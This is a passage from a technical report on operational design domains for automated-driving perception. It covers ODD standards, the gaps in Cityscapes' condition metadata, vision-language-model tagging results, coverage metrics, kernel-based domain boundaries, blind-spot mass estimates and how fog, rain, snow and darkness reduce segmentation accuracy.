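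ISO published the international standard, *Road Vehicles* (2023), as ISO 34503 in August 2023 and still lists that first edition as the published version. It keeps the three branches and adds rules for writing down the ODD, including statements of inclusion, exclusion and condition. PAS 1883 is no longer a separate taxonomy. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) describes the new edition as guidance on applying ISO 34503, without the superseded content. The thresholds above come from the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, so a team writing an ODD today should check them against ISO 34503.

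A third document, OpenODD 1.0.0, covers file formats. ASAM (2025), an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, released it in April 2025. Engineers can use it to write the inclusion and exclusion rules in spreadsheets or in machine-readable formats such as YAML, and to convert between the two. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a Volkswagen engineering manager has described how MOIA America, one of the group's companies, implements OpenODD.

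### The ODD that Cityscapes would support

Strictly speaking, an ODD belongs to a driving system. ISO uses the wider term "operational domain" for any set of operating conditions, including those in a dataset. The table shows what a developer could claim in an ODD based on Cityscapes alone. "Documented" means that the dataset's makers stated the value. "Inferable" means that someone could work it out from the date or from the GPS position, speed and outside temperature that the car recorded. "Unknown" means that the value is neither documented nor inferable.

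| Attribute | Value | Status | Basis or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 50 cities, mostly German, the rest in neighbouring countries | Documented | |
| Direction of travel | Right-hand traffic | Inferable | GPS |
| Road type, junctions, lanes | Mostly inner-city streets | Inferable | GPS and a map |
| Surface material | Varies by street | Inferable | GPS, where the map records paving |
| Surface condition | None | Unknown | Temperature can rule out ice, but not water |
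| Roadworks | None | Unknown | Ordinary maps don't keep past roadworks |
| Rain | Not heavy | Documented | No rate in mm/h |
| Snow | Not heavy, possibly none | Documented | No visibility limit |
| Fog | None | Unknown | No visibility reading |
| Air temperature | One reading per image | Inferable | Vehicle's sensor |
| Light | Day | Documented | No reading in lux |
| Height and direction of the sun | Computable per image | Inferable | GPS, date and clock time |
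| Cloud cover | None | Unknown | Temperature is a weak stand-in |
| Traffic density | On average 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles per image | Documented | Training and validation images only |
| Types of road user | People, riders and six classes of vehicle | Documented | Animals have no class of their own |
| Own speed | One reading per image | Inferable | Vehicle's sensors |

Inferring the sun's position requires the recording time of each image. Cordts and colleagues must have had at least the time of year, because they used it to balance the dataset's three parts.

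In BSI's sentence format, the core of the documented part would be:

> For regions, we allow [cities in Germany and neighbouring countries]. For illumination, we allow [day]. For rainfall, we do not allow [heavy rain]. For snowfall, we do not allow [heavy snow].

This short text includes more conditions than the recordings can support. Because a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, "day" covers every height and direction of the sun. Excluding only heavy rain still includes rain of up to 7.6 mm/h, although the makers never said they recorded in any rain.

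Season is missing from the table because it is not an attribute in the 2020 British taxonomy. ISO 34503 has no heading for it either. Yet time of year clearly affected the accuracy of Cordts and colleagues' network. Both taxonomies allow added attributes, so a team could add season, but only if it already suspected that season mattered.

### Wet roads, low sun and dusk

Cityscapes describes its weather as "good/medium", and similarly vague phrases appear elsewhere. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 13 people who work on automated driving, and one difficulty it reports is that nobody can say what "in good weather conditions" means. Such phrases are also hard to compare across descriptions.

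A street can stay wet and reflective for an hour after a shower, even under a blue sky. The 2020 taxonomy lists wet roads under scenery and rainfall under environmental conditions, so each can be specified separately. The phrase "good weather" doesn't separate them, so a reader can't tell whether it excludes only rain or wet streets as well. Sakaridis and colleagues' definition of normal conditions excludes precipitation and snow on the ground but leaves unclear whether wet streets are allowed.

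"Daytime" doesn't say how high the sun is. Its elevation h follows from

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H,

where φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and H is 15° for every hour since the sun was highest. In Stuttgart, one of the Cityscapes cities, the sun four hours past its highest point stands about 37° above the horizon in mid-June and about 12° in mid-October. By the clock it is a little after five in both cases, and both images would have the tag "day". In October, a car heading towards the sun would have it low in front of the camera, which is the case Hawkins warns about.

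Dusk is easier to define than to recognise. Under BSI's thresholds it counts as low-ambient lighting, between 1 and 2,000 lux, but so does midday under very thick cloud, which most people would call day. Nobody can simply read the light level from the Cityscapes images either, because each image has its own tone curve.

### Where tags come from

To apply a taxonomy to a dataset, each image has to be tagged with the taxonomy's values. One way is to have people tag the images by eye. A person can usually see that a road is wet or that snow is falling, but can't tell the precipitation rate in millimetres per hour from a still image. People also make mistakes when tagging, such as the day and night mix-ups in BDD100K.

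Another way is to look up the weather for the time and place of the recording. This gives a number, but it may be wrong for that street. BSI notes that rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, and that weather reports need some interpretation before they apply to a vehicle. Even if the record for half past two is 0 mm/h, the road could still be wet from a shower that ended at two.

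Software can also tag images or find them without tags. Abbaspour and colleagues describe an automated selection process that combines recorded metadata, map data from OpenStreetMap, and embeddings, which are numerical representations that let engineers search images with a phrase. More recently, researchers have tried vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. A team can add a condition by rewriting the instruction, without retraining the model.

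### Vision-language models as taggers

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in detail in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*. They extended part of the ISO 34503 taxonomy to 232 concepts and collected 2,320 images, ten for each concept. The concepts comprise 96 elements of scenery, 55 road markings, 42 "trigger conditions" such as a sign that is hard to read, 27 signs and 12 kinds of weather. They left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already find these well. The images come from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and most show daytime, so the test is weak evidence about tagging dusk or night.

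Each image has one correct label, the concept that dominates it. The score is recall, the share of images for which the model's answer includes that label. The first comparison covered nine ways of instructing one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The counts below are in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and exclude the image.

| Prompt | How it works | Tokens per image | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
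| Persona + chain of thought | Five expert roles, each with criteria to reason through before answering | 24,460 | 0.73 |
| Persona + chained reasoning | Five stages in sequence, each using earlier answers | 25,980 | 0.68 |
| Persona + label aliasing + taxonomy | Expert roles, with clearer names for vague labels | 12,258 | 0.65 |
| Persona decomposition | Five expert roles, one for each group of concepts | 2,117 | 0.59 |
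| Chained reasoning in one prompt | The same sequence of stages in a single request | 23,600 | 0.59 |
| Persona + retrieval | The model describes the image, then chooses with the help of the eight closest label descriptions | 1,512 | 0.53 |
| Flat list | All 232 labels in one list | 1,371 | 0.40 |
| Re-evaluation | The model checks its own first answer | 2,793 | 0.36 |
| Road-dependent | The model names the type of street, then chooses among labels that suit it | 372 | 0.22 |

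Several of the weaker methods make a later answer depend on an earlier one. Ünal and colleagues think early mistakes carry forward, which is plausible, since a model that labels a city street as a motorway then searches for the wrong things. But each prompt changes several features at once, so we can't tell from the table how much any one of them contributes. Part of the gain from expert roles may also come from asking five times, since five experts can together return more labels than a single request, and recall doesn't penalize extra labels.

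With the best prompt, the researchers then compared four models. GPT-4o scores 0.72 here and 0.73 above with the same prompt.

| Recall on | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
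| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Molmo is clearly behind, but the differences among the other three in weather mean little. The weather scores come from 120 images, so the uncertainty from chance alone is about eight percentage points either way. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may suit users who care most about bad weather, but it leads Gemini there by only about four images and trails Maverick.

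A more serious limit is that each image has only one recorded label, though a street image usually contains many of the 232 concepts. The model's other answers therefore can't be checked against the labels, and a model that returned all 232 labels for every image would have a perfect recall of 1. The prompt includes a warning that wrong answers carry a penalty, which should discourage guessing, but the test can't show whether it did.

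A second experiment in the same paper provides evidence that this matters. It used Mapillary Vistas images, whose annotations also allowed the researchers to measure precision, the share of reported elements that are actually present. Molmo's recall was 0.937, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.922, but its precision was 0.46, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o. More than half of the elements Molmo reported were wrong, yet a ranking by recall would have placed it above GPT-4o. Gemini had the highest recall, 0.977, with a precision of 0.71, while Maverick had a recall of 0.914 and a precision of 0.80. All four models had higher recall than in the first experiment, which the researchers attribute mainly to Vistas having fewer and coarser classes.

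False tags make a dataset look better covered than it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a wet road, and a model tags 73 of them "wet road" but also gives that tag to 5% of the dry-road images. It produces 568 "wet road" tags, of which 73 are correct. A planner who counts tags would conclude that the dataset has plenty of wet-road images and stop collecting them.

Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a vehicle to rely on while driving, but good enough for offline work that people check afterwards. Tagging a dataset is this kind of work. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but they would not remove the need for images with complete labels.

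### What engineers say about undocumented assumptions

Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people. Seven worked for two suppliers that sell directly to car makers, four for car makers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. The interviewees reported that developers make assumptions about where and when a system will operate but don't record them as assumptions, so colleagues later can't tell them from facts. The engineers who build a perception function often have no part in defining its conditions and may misread what someone else wrote.

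The companies differ on whether to start with the use case or the ODD. One interviewee described exploring a use case's setting first and deriving the ODD from it. Another starts with an initial ODD, selects the use cases that fit, and then widens both step by step. Heyn and colleagues add that the choice of training and validation data often implicitly limits a model to certain conditions. Training on Cityscapes, for example, in effect excludes night, whether or not the ODD mentions the time of day.

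All the interviewees wanted a standard format, and ISO 34503 has since appeared. The standard can give people a place to record their assumptions, but they still have to notice that they are making them.

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the ODD as a tool for collecting data. It draws on group interviews with 19 people at five companies. One interviewee explained that sorting camera images by the conditions in the ODD shows which conditions are missing and so helps direct further recording. If a model performs poorly at night or in snow, the team can select more images of those conditions. Some required images are still hard to get, such as those of animals, which someone has to search for frame by frame. These remarks by individuals are little evidence of how common the practice is, but they match the planning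 that Kroth and colleagues recommend.

### Dataset requirements in safety standards

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, formalizes this link between the ODD and data. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers map each safety requirement and each aspect of the ODD to a dataset requirement. They then design and build the dataset, verify that it meets its specification, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it while the system is in use. The properties to check include accuracy, completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability.

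Completeness also applies to metadata. A dataset is incomplete if it has no night images for a vehicle that is supposed to drive at night, or if it lacks required information about its images. Cityscapes would fail the first test for a night-time vehicle. It would fail the second for a daytime vehicle whose ODD limits fog or excludes wet roads, because its metadata covers neither condition. Independence means the absence of leakage, and the split by city is a strength of Cityscapes in this respect.

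ISO 21448 places fewer direct requirements on datasets. It covers hazards caused by a system's limited performance rather than by faults, and developers following it repeatedly look for the events that trigger these hazards. A team that identifies low sun as a trigger will need recordings of low sun, but Rabe finds in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that the standard lacks explicit support for managing datasets.

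Rabe's doctoral project is meant to fill this gap in five steps. Developers describe the ODD in plain language, identify its dimensions, such as weather and road type, and turn these into a formal set of scenarios. They then examine the dataset along the same dimensions, remove images the ODD doesn't require, and record any required images that are missing. The scenarios matter because a dataset can include both rain and junctions but no rainy junctions. Rabe plans to try the method on Cityscapes, among other datasets, but has not yet reported results.

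### Can a list specify what a camera sees?

All of this work assumes that a list of conditions is a useful description of a set of images. One reason to doubt this is Abrecht and colleagues' point that nobody can specify conditions at the level of pixels. But even much broader categories are hard to specify. An engineer interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues asked how anyone would define coverage for children in the street. The team could count children by their size in the image or by their surroundings and still not know whether it had enough variety. Any list has to stop at some level of detail, and a model may fail because of a difference finer than that.

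ISO states that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place where a vehicle operates. In an early concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM accepts that the list of attributes can never be exhaustive, and defines an ODD as complete when every attribute on the list is either inside or outside it, with a clear boundary. ASAM also wants ODDs to be measurable, verifiable and readable by people, because engineers, regulators and road operators all have to use them.

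The argument for the list is that people can audit it. A regulator can read "night: not allowed", look for night images in the training data and ask what the vehicle does at sunset. Nobody can do this with six million colour values, or with a similarity score that doesn't show which condition is unfamiliar. This seems right, but an audit finds a gap only if the list includes the condition. An auditor who checked Cityscapes against the standard headings would have no reason to look at the time of year. But once Cordts and colleagues had measured its effect, anyone could add it to the list and check the next dataset.

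Under ASAM's rule, a developer must also decide how to treat the four unknown rows in the Cityscapes table. A cautious developer would put wet roads outside the ODD, since nobody can show that the dataset contains them. The vehicle would then have to stop driving itself after every shower, even though a dataset recorded over several months in Germany very probably includes some wet streets. Tagging the 5,000 finely labelled images for wet roads by eye would take about 14 hours, at ten seconds per image.

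## Computing a boundary from recorded conditions

A team can list recorded conditions in a table with one row per recording and one column per condition, such as light level, rain rate or traffic density. Tagging the Cityscapes images for wet roads would fill one column. With enough columns, the team can compute the boundary of the recorded conditions instead of describing it in words. An image then counts as in-distribution if its measured conditions lie inside that boundary, a test that doesn't use the image's pixels.

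### Which combinations the data cover

Dataset descriptions usually give one attribute at a time. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving dataset with 84% of its data from daytime, 9% from night and 7% from twilight. It separately reports 70% dry roads, 25% wet roads and 5% snow or ice. From these figures, the share of data from wet roads at night could be anywhere from zero to 9%. It would be about 2% if light and road surface were independent, but they may not be. *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, 2024) also lists weather and time of day in separate columns for several common datasets. A reader can work out the combinations only in an extreme case such as KITTI, which is 100% clear or cloudy and 100% day.

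An invented set of 1,000 recordings shows what separate totals can hide.

| | Dry | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 600 | 250 | 850 |
| Night | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The dataset has at least 150 recordings each for day, night, dry and rain, but none of rain at night. A checklist of individual conditions would not reveal this gap, which leaves a model trained on the dataset with no examples of wet streets lit by headlights at night.

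Whether that empty cell belongs to the ODD depends on whether the definition is restrictive or permissive. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes a restrictive definition as including only what it specifies, and a permissive one as generally including everything it does not exclude. Under a permissive definition, rain at night is part of the ODD unless someone notices the gap and excludes it.

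Filling every cell soon becomes impossible as the number of conditions grows. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) give an example in which 20 conditions with three values each produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. They propose checking small groups of conditions instead. Checking pairs involves 1,710 cells, because there are 190 pairs of conditions and each has nine combinations of values. Planners can also require more recordings in important cells. If they give night and rain a weight of three each and multiply the weights, the cell for rain at night needs nine recordings. They can also exclude impossible combinations from the count.

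*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) works through a smaller case with three kinds of weather, three road surfaces, and straight or curved roads. These conditions form 18 full combinations and 21 pairs (nine of weather and surface, six of weather and shape, and six of surface and shape). A sunny, straight stone road and a rainy, curved tarmac road together cover six of the 21 pairs. Adding a cloudy, curved mud road brings the count to nine.

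A dataset can cover every pair of conditions and still miss a dangerous combination of three. For example, if weather, time of day and traffic each have two values, four recordings can cover all twelve pairs: a dry day in light traffic, a rainy day in heavy traffic, a dry night in heavy traffic, and a rainy night in light traffic. None of these recordings shows a rainy night in heavy traffic.

The categories are another weakness, since "rain" covers both drizzle and a cloudburst. *Real-Time Environment Condition Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises driving datasets such as nuScenes for very coarse weather annotations with no measure of intensity. If the table holds numbers instead of categories, each recording becomes a point in a space with one axis per attribute, and the boundary becomes a shape in that space.

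### Ranges and polytopes

The simplest boundary is a box, which accepts every value between the lowest and highest recorded for each attribute. Suppose the table has a light score from 0 (night) to 1 (full day) and a rain rate in millimetres per hour, and that the recordings lie near three points: a dry night (0, 0), a dry day (1, 0) and a rainy day (1, 5). The box includes every combination of light from 0 to 1 and rain from 0 to 5 mm/h, so it includes a rainy night (0, 5) even though none was recorded.

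Some corners of a box are combinations of conditions that can't occur. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an aircraft take-off system whose domain covers altitudes up to 15,000 feet and speeds from standstill upwards. An aircraft at a standstill at 15,000 feet satisfies both ranges, but there are no runways that high.

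A convex polytope can cut off such corners. It is a region with flat sides, defined by a list of linear inequalities, usually written Ax ≤ b. The smallest one that contains all the recordings is their convex hull. For the three points above it is a triangle:

rain ≥ 0, light ≤ 1, rain ≤ 5 × light.

The third inequality lets the permitted rain depend on the light, which separate ranges can't do, and it excludes the rainy night. But the triangle still includes rain of 2 mm/h at a light score of 0.5, which is rain at dusk, and nobody recorded that either. The triangle is convex, so it contains every point on the straight line between any two points inside it. A convex boundary therefore includes any hole in the recorded conditions and any indentation in their outline.

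A team could describe a more complicated region with several polytopes, but someone has to decide how many to use and where to put them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider polytopes suitable for domains that experts define but not for those computed from data. Their method instead derives the region's shape from the recordings.

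### A kernel around each recording

Christensen and colleagues start by setting some recordings aside for later. They merge any remaining recordings that differ by less than the instruments can measure, so that a car waiting at a red light does not count as hundreds of separate observations. Each recording left after merging becomes an *anchor point*. They also rescale the attributes to comparable ranges, since otherwise the result would depend on whether rainfall was in millimetres or inches.

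Each anchor xᵢ then gets a *local affinity*, a number between 0 and 1 that is highest at the anchor and falls off around it. For a single attribute and a kernel of width σ, it is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²).

With several attributes, each has its own width. The total affinity combines the local ones:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)).

If the local affinities were independent probabilities that each anchor supports x, their combined value would be the probability that at least one anchor does. Several anchors at a moderate distance can therefore give a point enough support even when no single anchor would, and the total never exceeds 1.

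In an example with one attribute, the anchors are at 0 and 1 and the kernel width is 0.5. At x = 0.5, each anchor contributes exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so the affinity α is 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85. At x = 2, the anchor at 1 contributes exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 and the anchor at 0 contributes almost nothing, so α is about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the accepted region runs from about −0.59 to 1.59. If the second anchor were at 3, the affinity halfway between the two would be only about 0.02, so the kernels would exclude that gap, which a simple range from 0 to 3 would include.

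Christensen and colleagues calculate the maximum kernel width from the data instead of fixing the width at 0.5. They multiply the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour by √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors, which gives about 2.6 times the median distance for 1,000 anchors. An anchor far from its nearest neighbour gets a narrower kernel, so one odd recording adds little to the domain. Merging repeated recordings matters here because duplicates reduce the median distance and so narrow every kernel.

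Sometimes a team also knows that certain points are outside the domain. The algorithm finds the outside point with the highest affinity and the kernel that contributes most to it, shrinks that kernel by a fixed factor, and repeats this until every known outside point has an affinity below a chosen limit. The researchers prove that the process always ends. In the example with anchors at 0 and 1, suppose x = 2 is known to be outside and the limit is 0.1. Multiplying σ² for the kernel at 1 by 0.8 lowers the affinity at 2 from 0.14 to 0.08. Excluding this point also slightly lowers the affinity elsewhere, such as at 0.5, where it falls from 0.85 to 0.82.

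The team sets the threshold last, using the recordings it set aside at the start. It first decides how often it can accept excluding a condition that belongs to the domain, say 10% of the time. With 99 held-out recordings, it sorts their affinities and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. A new recording from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. This guarantee applies only while new conditions come from the same source as the held-out ones, and it does not limit how many conditions from outside the domain the boundary lets in.

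### How well the computed region fits

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on invented domains, where the correct boundary is known. They measured how much the computed region overlapped the true one, using intersection over union applied to areas of the condition space instead of pixels. The results below are for 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5.

| Shape of the true domain | Kernel method | Convex hull |
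|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |

The hull does well on the ring only because the hole is small, a sixteenth of the disc's area. It still accepts the entire hole, while the kernel method's errors are mostly near the true edges.

The more relevant comparison may be with kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method for estimating where data lie. It separated inside from outside points slightly better than Christensen and colleagues' method on all four of the two-dimensional shapes tested. Christensen and colleagues, who don't claim to estimate densities better, wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on the order of the recordings and that reliably excludes the known outside points, because both properties help in a safety argument.

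The method did much worse on a domain with five attributes, accepting 86% of the points outside the true domain when the threshold was fixed at 0.5. In a separate test with thresholds set from held-out data, it rejected at least 93.6% of outside points on all three domains tested, including the one with five attributes. A team therefore can't assume that 0.5 is the right threshold.

The only real case was in aviation and involved two simplified versions of a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The vertical version had 622,110 anchors and four usable attributes: the difference in altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. The horizontal version had 385,925 anchors and seven attributes. Christensen and colleagues compared the computed domains with the known ones,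 using a million test points for each.

With a threshold that allowed 10% false exclusions, over 99% of the accepted points were in the known domain. But the method accepted only 59% of the known vertical domain and 46% of the horizontal one. According to the researchers, the recorded flights never entered large parts of the permitted space. These low figures don't violate the 10% limit, because the limit weights conditions by how often they occur in the recordings, while the test points were spread much more widely.

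The known domains here are plain boxes, so they are a poor test of complicated shapes. The researchers therefore cut a hole in the vertical data by removing all recordings with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in the hole, and the kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%. When the researchers used the removed recordings as known outside points, the kernel method's rate fell to 0.55%.

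Street data would bring other difficulties. The horizontal version treats headings of −179° and 179° as far apart, although they differ by only two degrees, and the direction of the sun or the time of day would cause the same problem. The method also treats differences between category codes as distances. If asphalt is coded as 1, gravel as 2 and cobblestones as 3, then cobblestones count as twice as far from asphalt as gravel is. These encoding choices are easy to overlook, and they would change the boundary.

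### Estimating what the recordings missed

A boundary shows which conditions have support in the data but not how often a vehicle will meet the others. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure for this. They divide the possible conditions into separate states, such as "night, rain, heavy traffic", and define the blind-spot mass as

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x) · 1[Nₙ(x) < τ],

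where P(x) is the probability of meeting state x in operation, Nₙ(x) is the number of times it occurs in n recordings, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sum is the probability of meeting a state with fewer than τ recordings behind it.

Nobody knows P(x), least of all for states that never appear in the data. For τ = 1, the probability of a completely unrecorded state, there is an estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

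Bₙ(1) ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of states recorded exactly once. Suppose a team has 1,000 recordings with these counts.

| Recordings of the state | Number of states | Recordings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 or more | 25 | 860 |

Of the 1,000 recordings, 30 have a state that appears in no other recording, so an estimated 3% of future driving would take place in states that the team has never recorded. If one recording is removed at random, the chance that its state is missing from the other 999 is 30/1,000. The next scene on the road has about the same chance of being in a state missing from the recordings.

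The same reasoning applies to states with few recordings. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of all states with exactly r recordings is (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁/n. For τ = 5, summing this over r = 0 to 4 gives (30 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 20)/1,000, or 14%.

Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 for each of two datasets, one of 1,674 short stretches of movement data from wrist-worn sensors and one of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They calculated these figures by using each state's share of the recordings, Nₙ(x)/n, as its probability, so the figures are not Good-Turing estimates, despite the paper's title. For the table above, this method gives 12% instead of 14%. For τ = 1 it always gives zero, because a state without recordings has a share of zero, so it can't measure the total probability of unrecorded states, which Good and Turing's formula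 was designed to estimate.

They also take the agreement between the two datasets as evidence that thin support is a general property of deployed models, but this evidence is weak because the result depends on how finely someone divides the states. In a third dataset, with 1,533 stretches of movement, the blind-spot mass rose as the division went from 14 activities to 44 states and then to 78. With fine enough divisions, almost any dataset would reach 95%, and with a single state the blind-spot mass would fall to zero. The measure is more useful for comparing two datasets under the same division, or for finding the states that most need more recordings.

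For driving, the choice of what to count matters just as much. The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent draws, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. If a dataset contains a single ten-minute drive on a rainy night, recorded at 17 frames a second, counting frames gives that state 10,200 observations and makes it look very well supported, while counting drives gives it one.

The recordings must also come from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. If a team never records at night, no night state is recorded exactly once, so night adds nothing to f₁. A dataset like Cityscapes could therefore have a very low estimated blind-spot mass and still contain no recordings from the night, which makes up half of the hours in a year.

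### Conditions that nobody measured

All these methods depend on which columns the table includes. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, altitude and speed define the domain of a take-off model, but air temperature is missing. Speed is given as a Mach number, which is relative to the speed of sound and so depends on air temperature. On a warmer day than those in the training data, a reading can lie well inside both ranges and still lead the model to a response that suits a different speed. Monitoring may not help, because engineers who could detect such cases would already have added the parameter. A processing error can have a similar effect. For example, an altitude of 20,000 feet entered as 2,000 falls well inside the domain.

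Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, brightness and noise to their runway detector's test images but left the recorded positions and angles unchanged. Their ODD monitor used only those positions and angles as input, so it could not detect any of the changes. The share of images with an error rose from 20% on the original test set to 29% with fog, 61% with extra brightness and 82% with noise, each at its strongest level.

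Many driving datasets also lack these columns. *BATON* (2026), a dataset about when drivers hand control to and from driver assistance, has no weather attributes, and local time can be estimated for only 221 of its routes. For Cityscapes, a team could use outside temperature, the height of the sun, the car's speed and the numbers of people and vehicles. A kernel boundary on these attributes would exclude deep night, when the sun is far below any recorded height. It would probably also exclude much of January, even without a column for season. But it would not distinguish a wet street from a dry one on a mild June afternoon.

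### Recorded, permitted and accurate

A kernel boundary marks where recordings are dense, which Christensen and colleagues warn is not the same as where operation is safe. The boundary includes unsafe conditions that are in the data and excludes acceptable ones that nobody recorded. The first problem could be common in street data, because a recording of dense fog shows only that a human drove in it. Points known to lie outside the operating conditions help only where somebody has already identified the danger.

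Kaakai and colleagues use data more cautiously, to narrow a domain that engineers have already stated. Their take-off system is supposed to work from 1,300 feet below sea level upwards, but they have too little data for airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The system's requirement doesn't change, so the engineers have to find another solution for the lower airports. Stating the requirement first seems better for driving too, because a boundary computed from the data alone would leave out rainy nights, with no record that a city service had to run on them.

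Even a well-drawn boundary need not separate accurate from inaccurate predictions. Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into two parts:

Acc = (1 − B) · Acc(supported) + B · Acc(thin).

If the blind-spot mass (the share of driving in thinly supported states) is 14%, and accuracy is 95% in well-supported states and 60% in thinly supported ones, overall accuracy is about 90%. The paper describes this result as a ceiling that coverage imposes on accuracy. The formula alone sets no such ceiling, because accuracy in thinly supported states can be as high as in the others, so developers have to measure both coverage and accuracy.

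Dario and colleagues' results show how little the boundary can contribute. On the original test images, their ODD monitor reduced undetected errors from 20.2% to 15.6% of all images, but it rejected 20.5% of the images to do so, and most of those had been correct. The error rate among the accepted images was 19.6% (15.6/79.5), almost the same as without the monitor.

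## What changes in weather and light do to accuracy

Much of the evidence on how driving models perform in bad weather and at night comes from the labelled images in ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which Sakaridis and colleagues released in 2021 and later extended. Here, an image counts as in-distribution if its weather and light match the conditions listed for Cityscapes. ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images are therefore out-of-distribution for a model trained on Cityscapes because of covariate shift. Segmentation scores below are mIoU, or IoU for single classes, in per cent.

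### How each condition alters the image

Fog scatters light, so part of the light from an object never reaches the camera and scattered daylight takes its place. The usual model for uniform fog is

I = tJ + (1 − t)A,

where J is an object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself, I the brightness that the camera records, and t the share of light that survives the distance d to the object. In terms of the meteorological optical range, t = 0.05^(d/MOR). Suppose the MOR is 200 m, the fog has a brightness of 200, and a pedestrian in a coat of brightness 40 stands in front of a wall of brightness 100. At 50 m the coat reads 124 and the wall 153. At 150 m they read 183 and 189, so a difference of 60 has shrunk to 6.

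Fog reduces accuracy most for small and distant objects. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, on each of the four conditions and tested each copy in the condition it was trained on. The fog model's IoU for persons was 53.5, compared with 67.4 to 78.2 for the other three models. IoU for riders and bicycles was also lowest in fog.

Rain leaves drops on the windscreen, streaks the view and makes the road reflective. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICM*, a paper on adapting models to bad weather, that a wet sidewalk can then look like road. Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *WeatherProof* that fine drops can also produce haze, and that the humid air that brings rain often brings fog as well.

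Falling snow hides parts of the scene, while lying snow changes the surfaces and covers the kerb that separates road from sidewalk. Road and sidewalk both had their lowest scores in snow, with sidewalk at 70.9 compared with at least 75.9 in other conditions.

Darkness makes images noisier, because the random error in a count of photons is about the square root of the count. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has an error of about 1%, and one that collects 100 has an error of 10%. The light also comes from headlights and street lamps, which leave bright patches with very little light between them, and the sky turns from the brightest part of the image into one of the darkest. The night model scored 84.2 on sky, compared with at least 97.6 in the other conditions, and 54.4 on traffic signs, compared with at least 71.7.

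These class scores also depend on which objects were in the street, because nothing ensures that the four sets of images show the same mix of scenes. The night model's IoU for trucks was 8.3, compared with 61.7 or more in the other three conditions. Darkness could explain this gap, but so could a small number of trucks in the night images.

### Recording and labelling ACDC

Sakaridis and colleagues defined normal conditions as clear weather in daytime and used them as the baseline for the recordings. They drove around Switzerland for several days, mostly in towns but also on motorways and in the countryside. Each adverse recording had only one of the four conditions, and they kept only the stretches where it was intense. They then repeated the route in normal conditions and used GPS readings to match each adverse frame to a clear one from roughly the same spot.

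ACDC has 4,006 images selected from recordings made in adverse conditions, with 1,006 taken at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. It uses the 19 Cityscapes classes and, like Cityscapes, takes its training, validation and test images from separate places. The selection favours clear contrasts, so ACDC is of little use for studying drizzle or dusk, and of no use for rain at night. A developer can learn from it that accuracy falls between a clear day and thick fog, but not the visibility at which it starts to fall.

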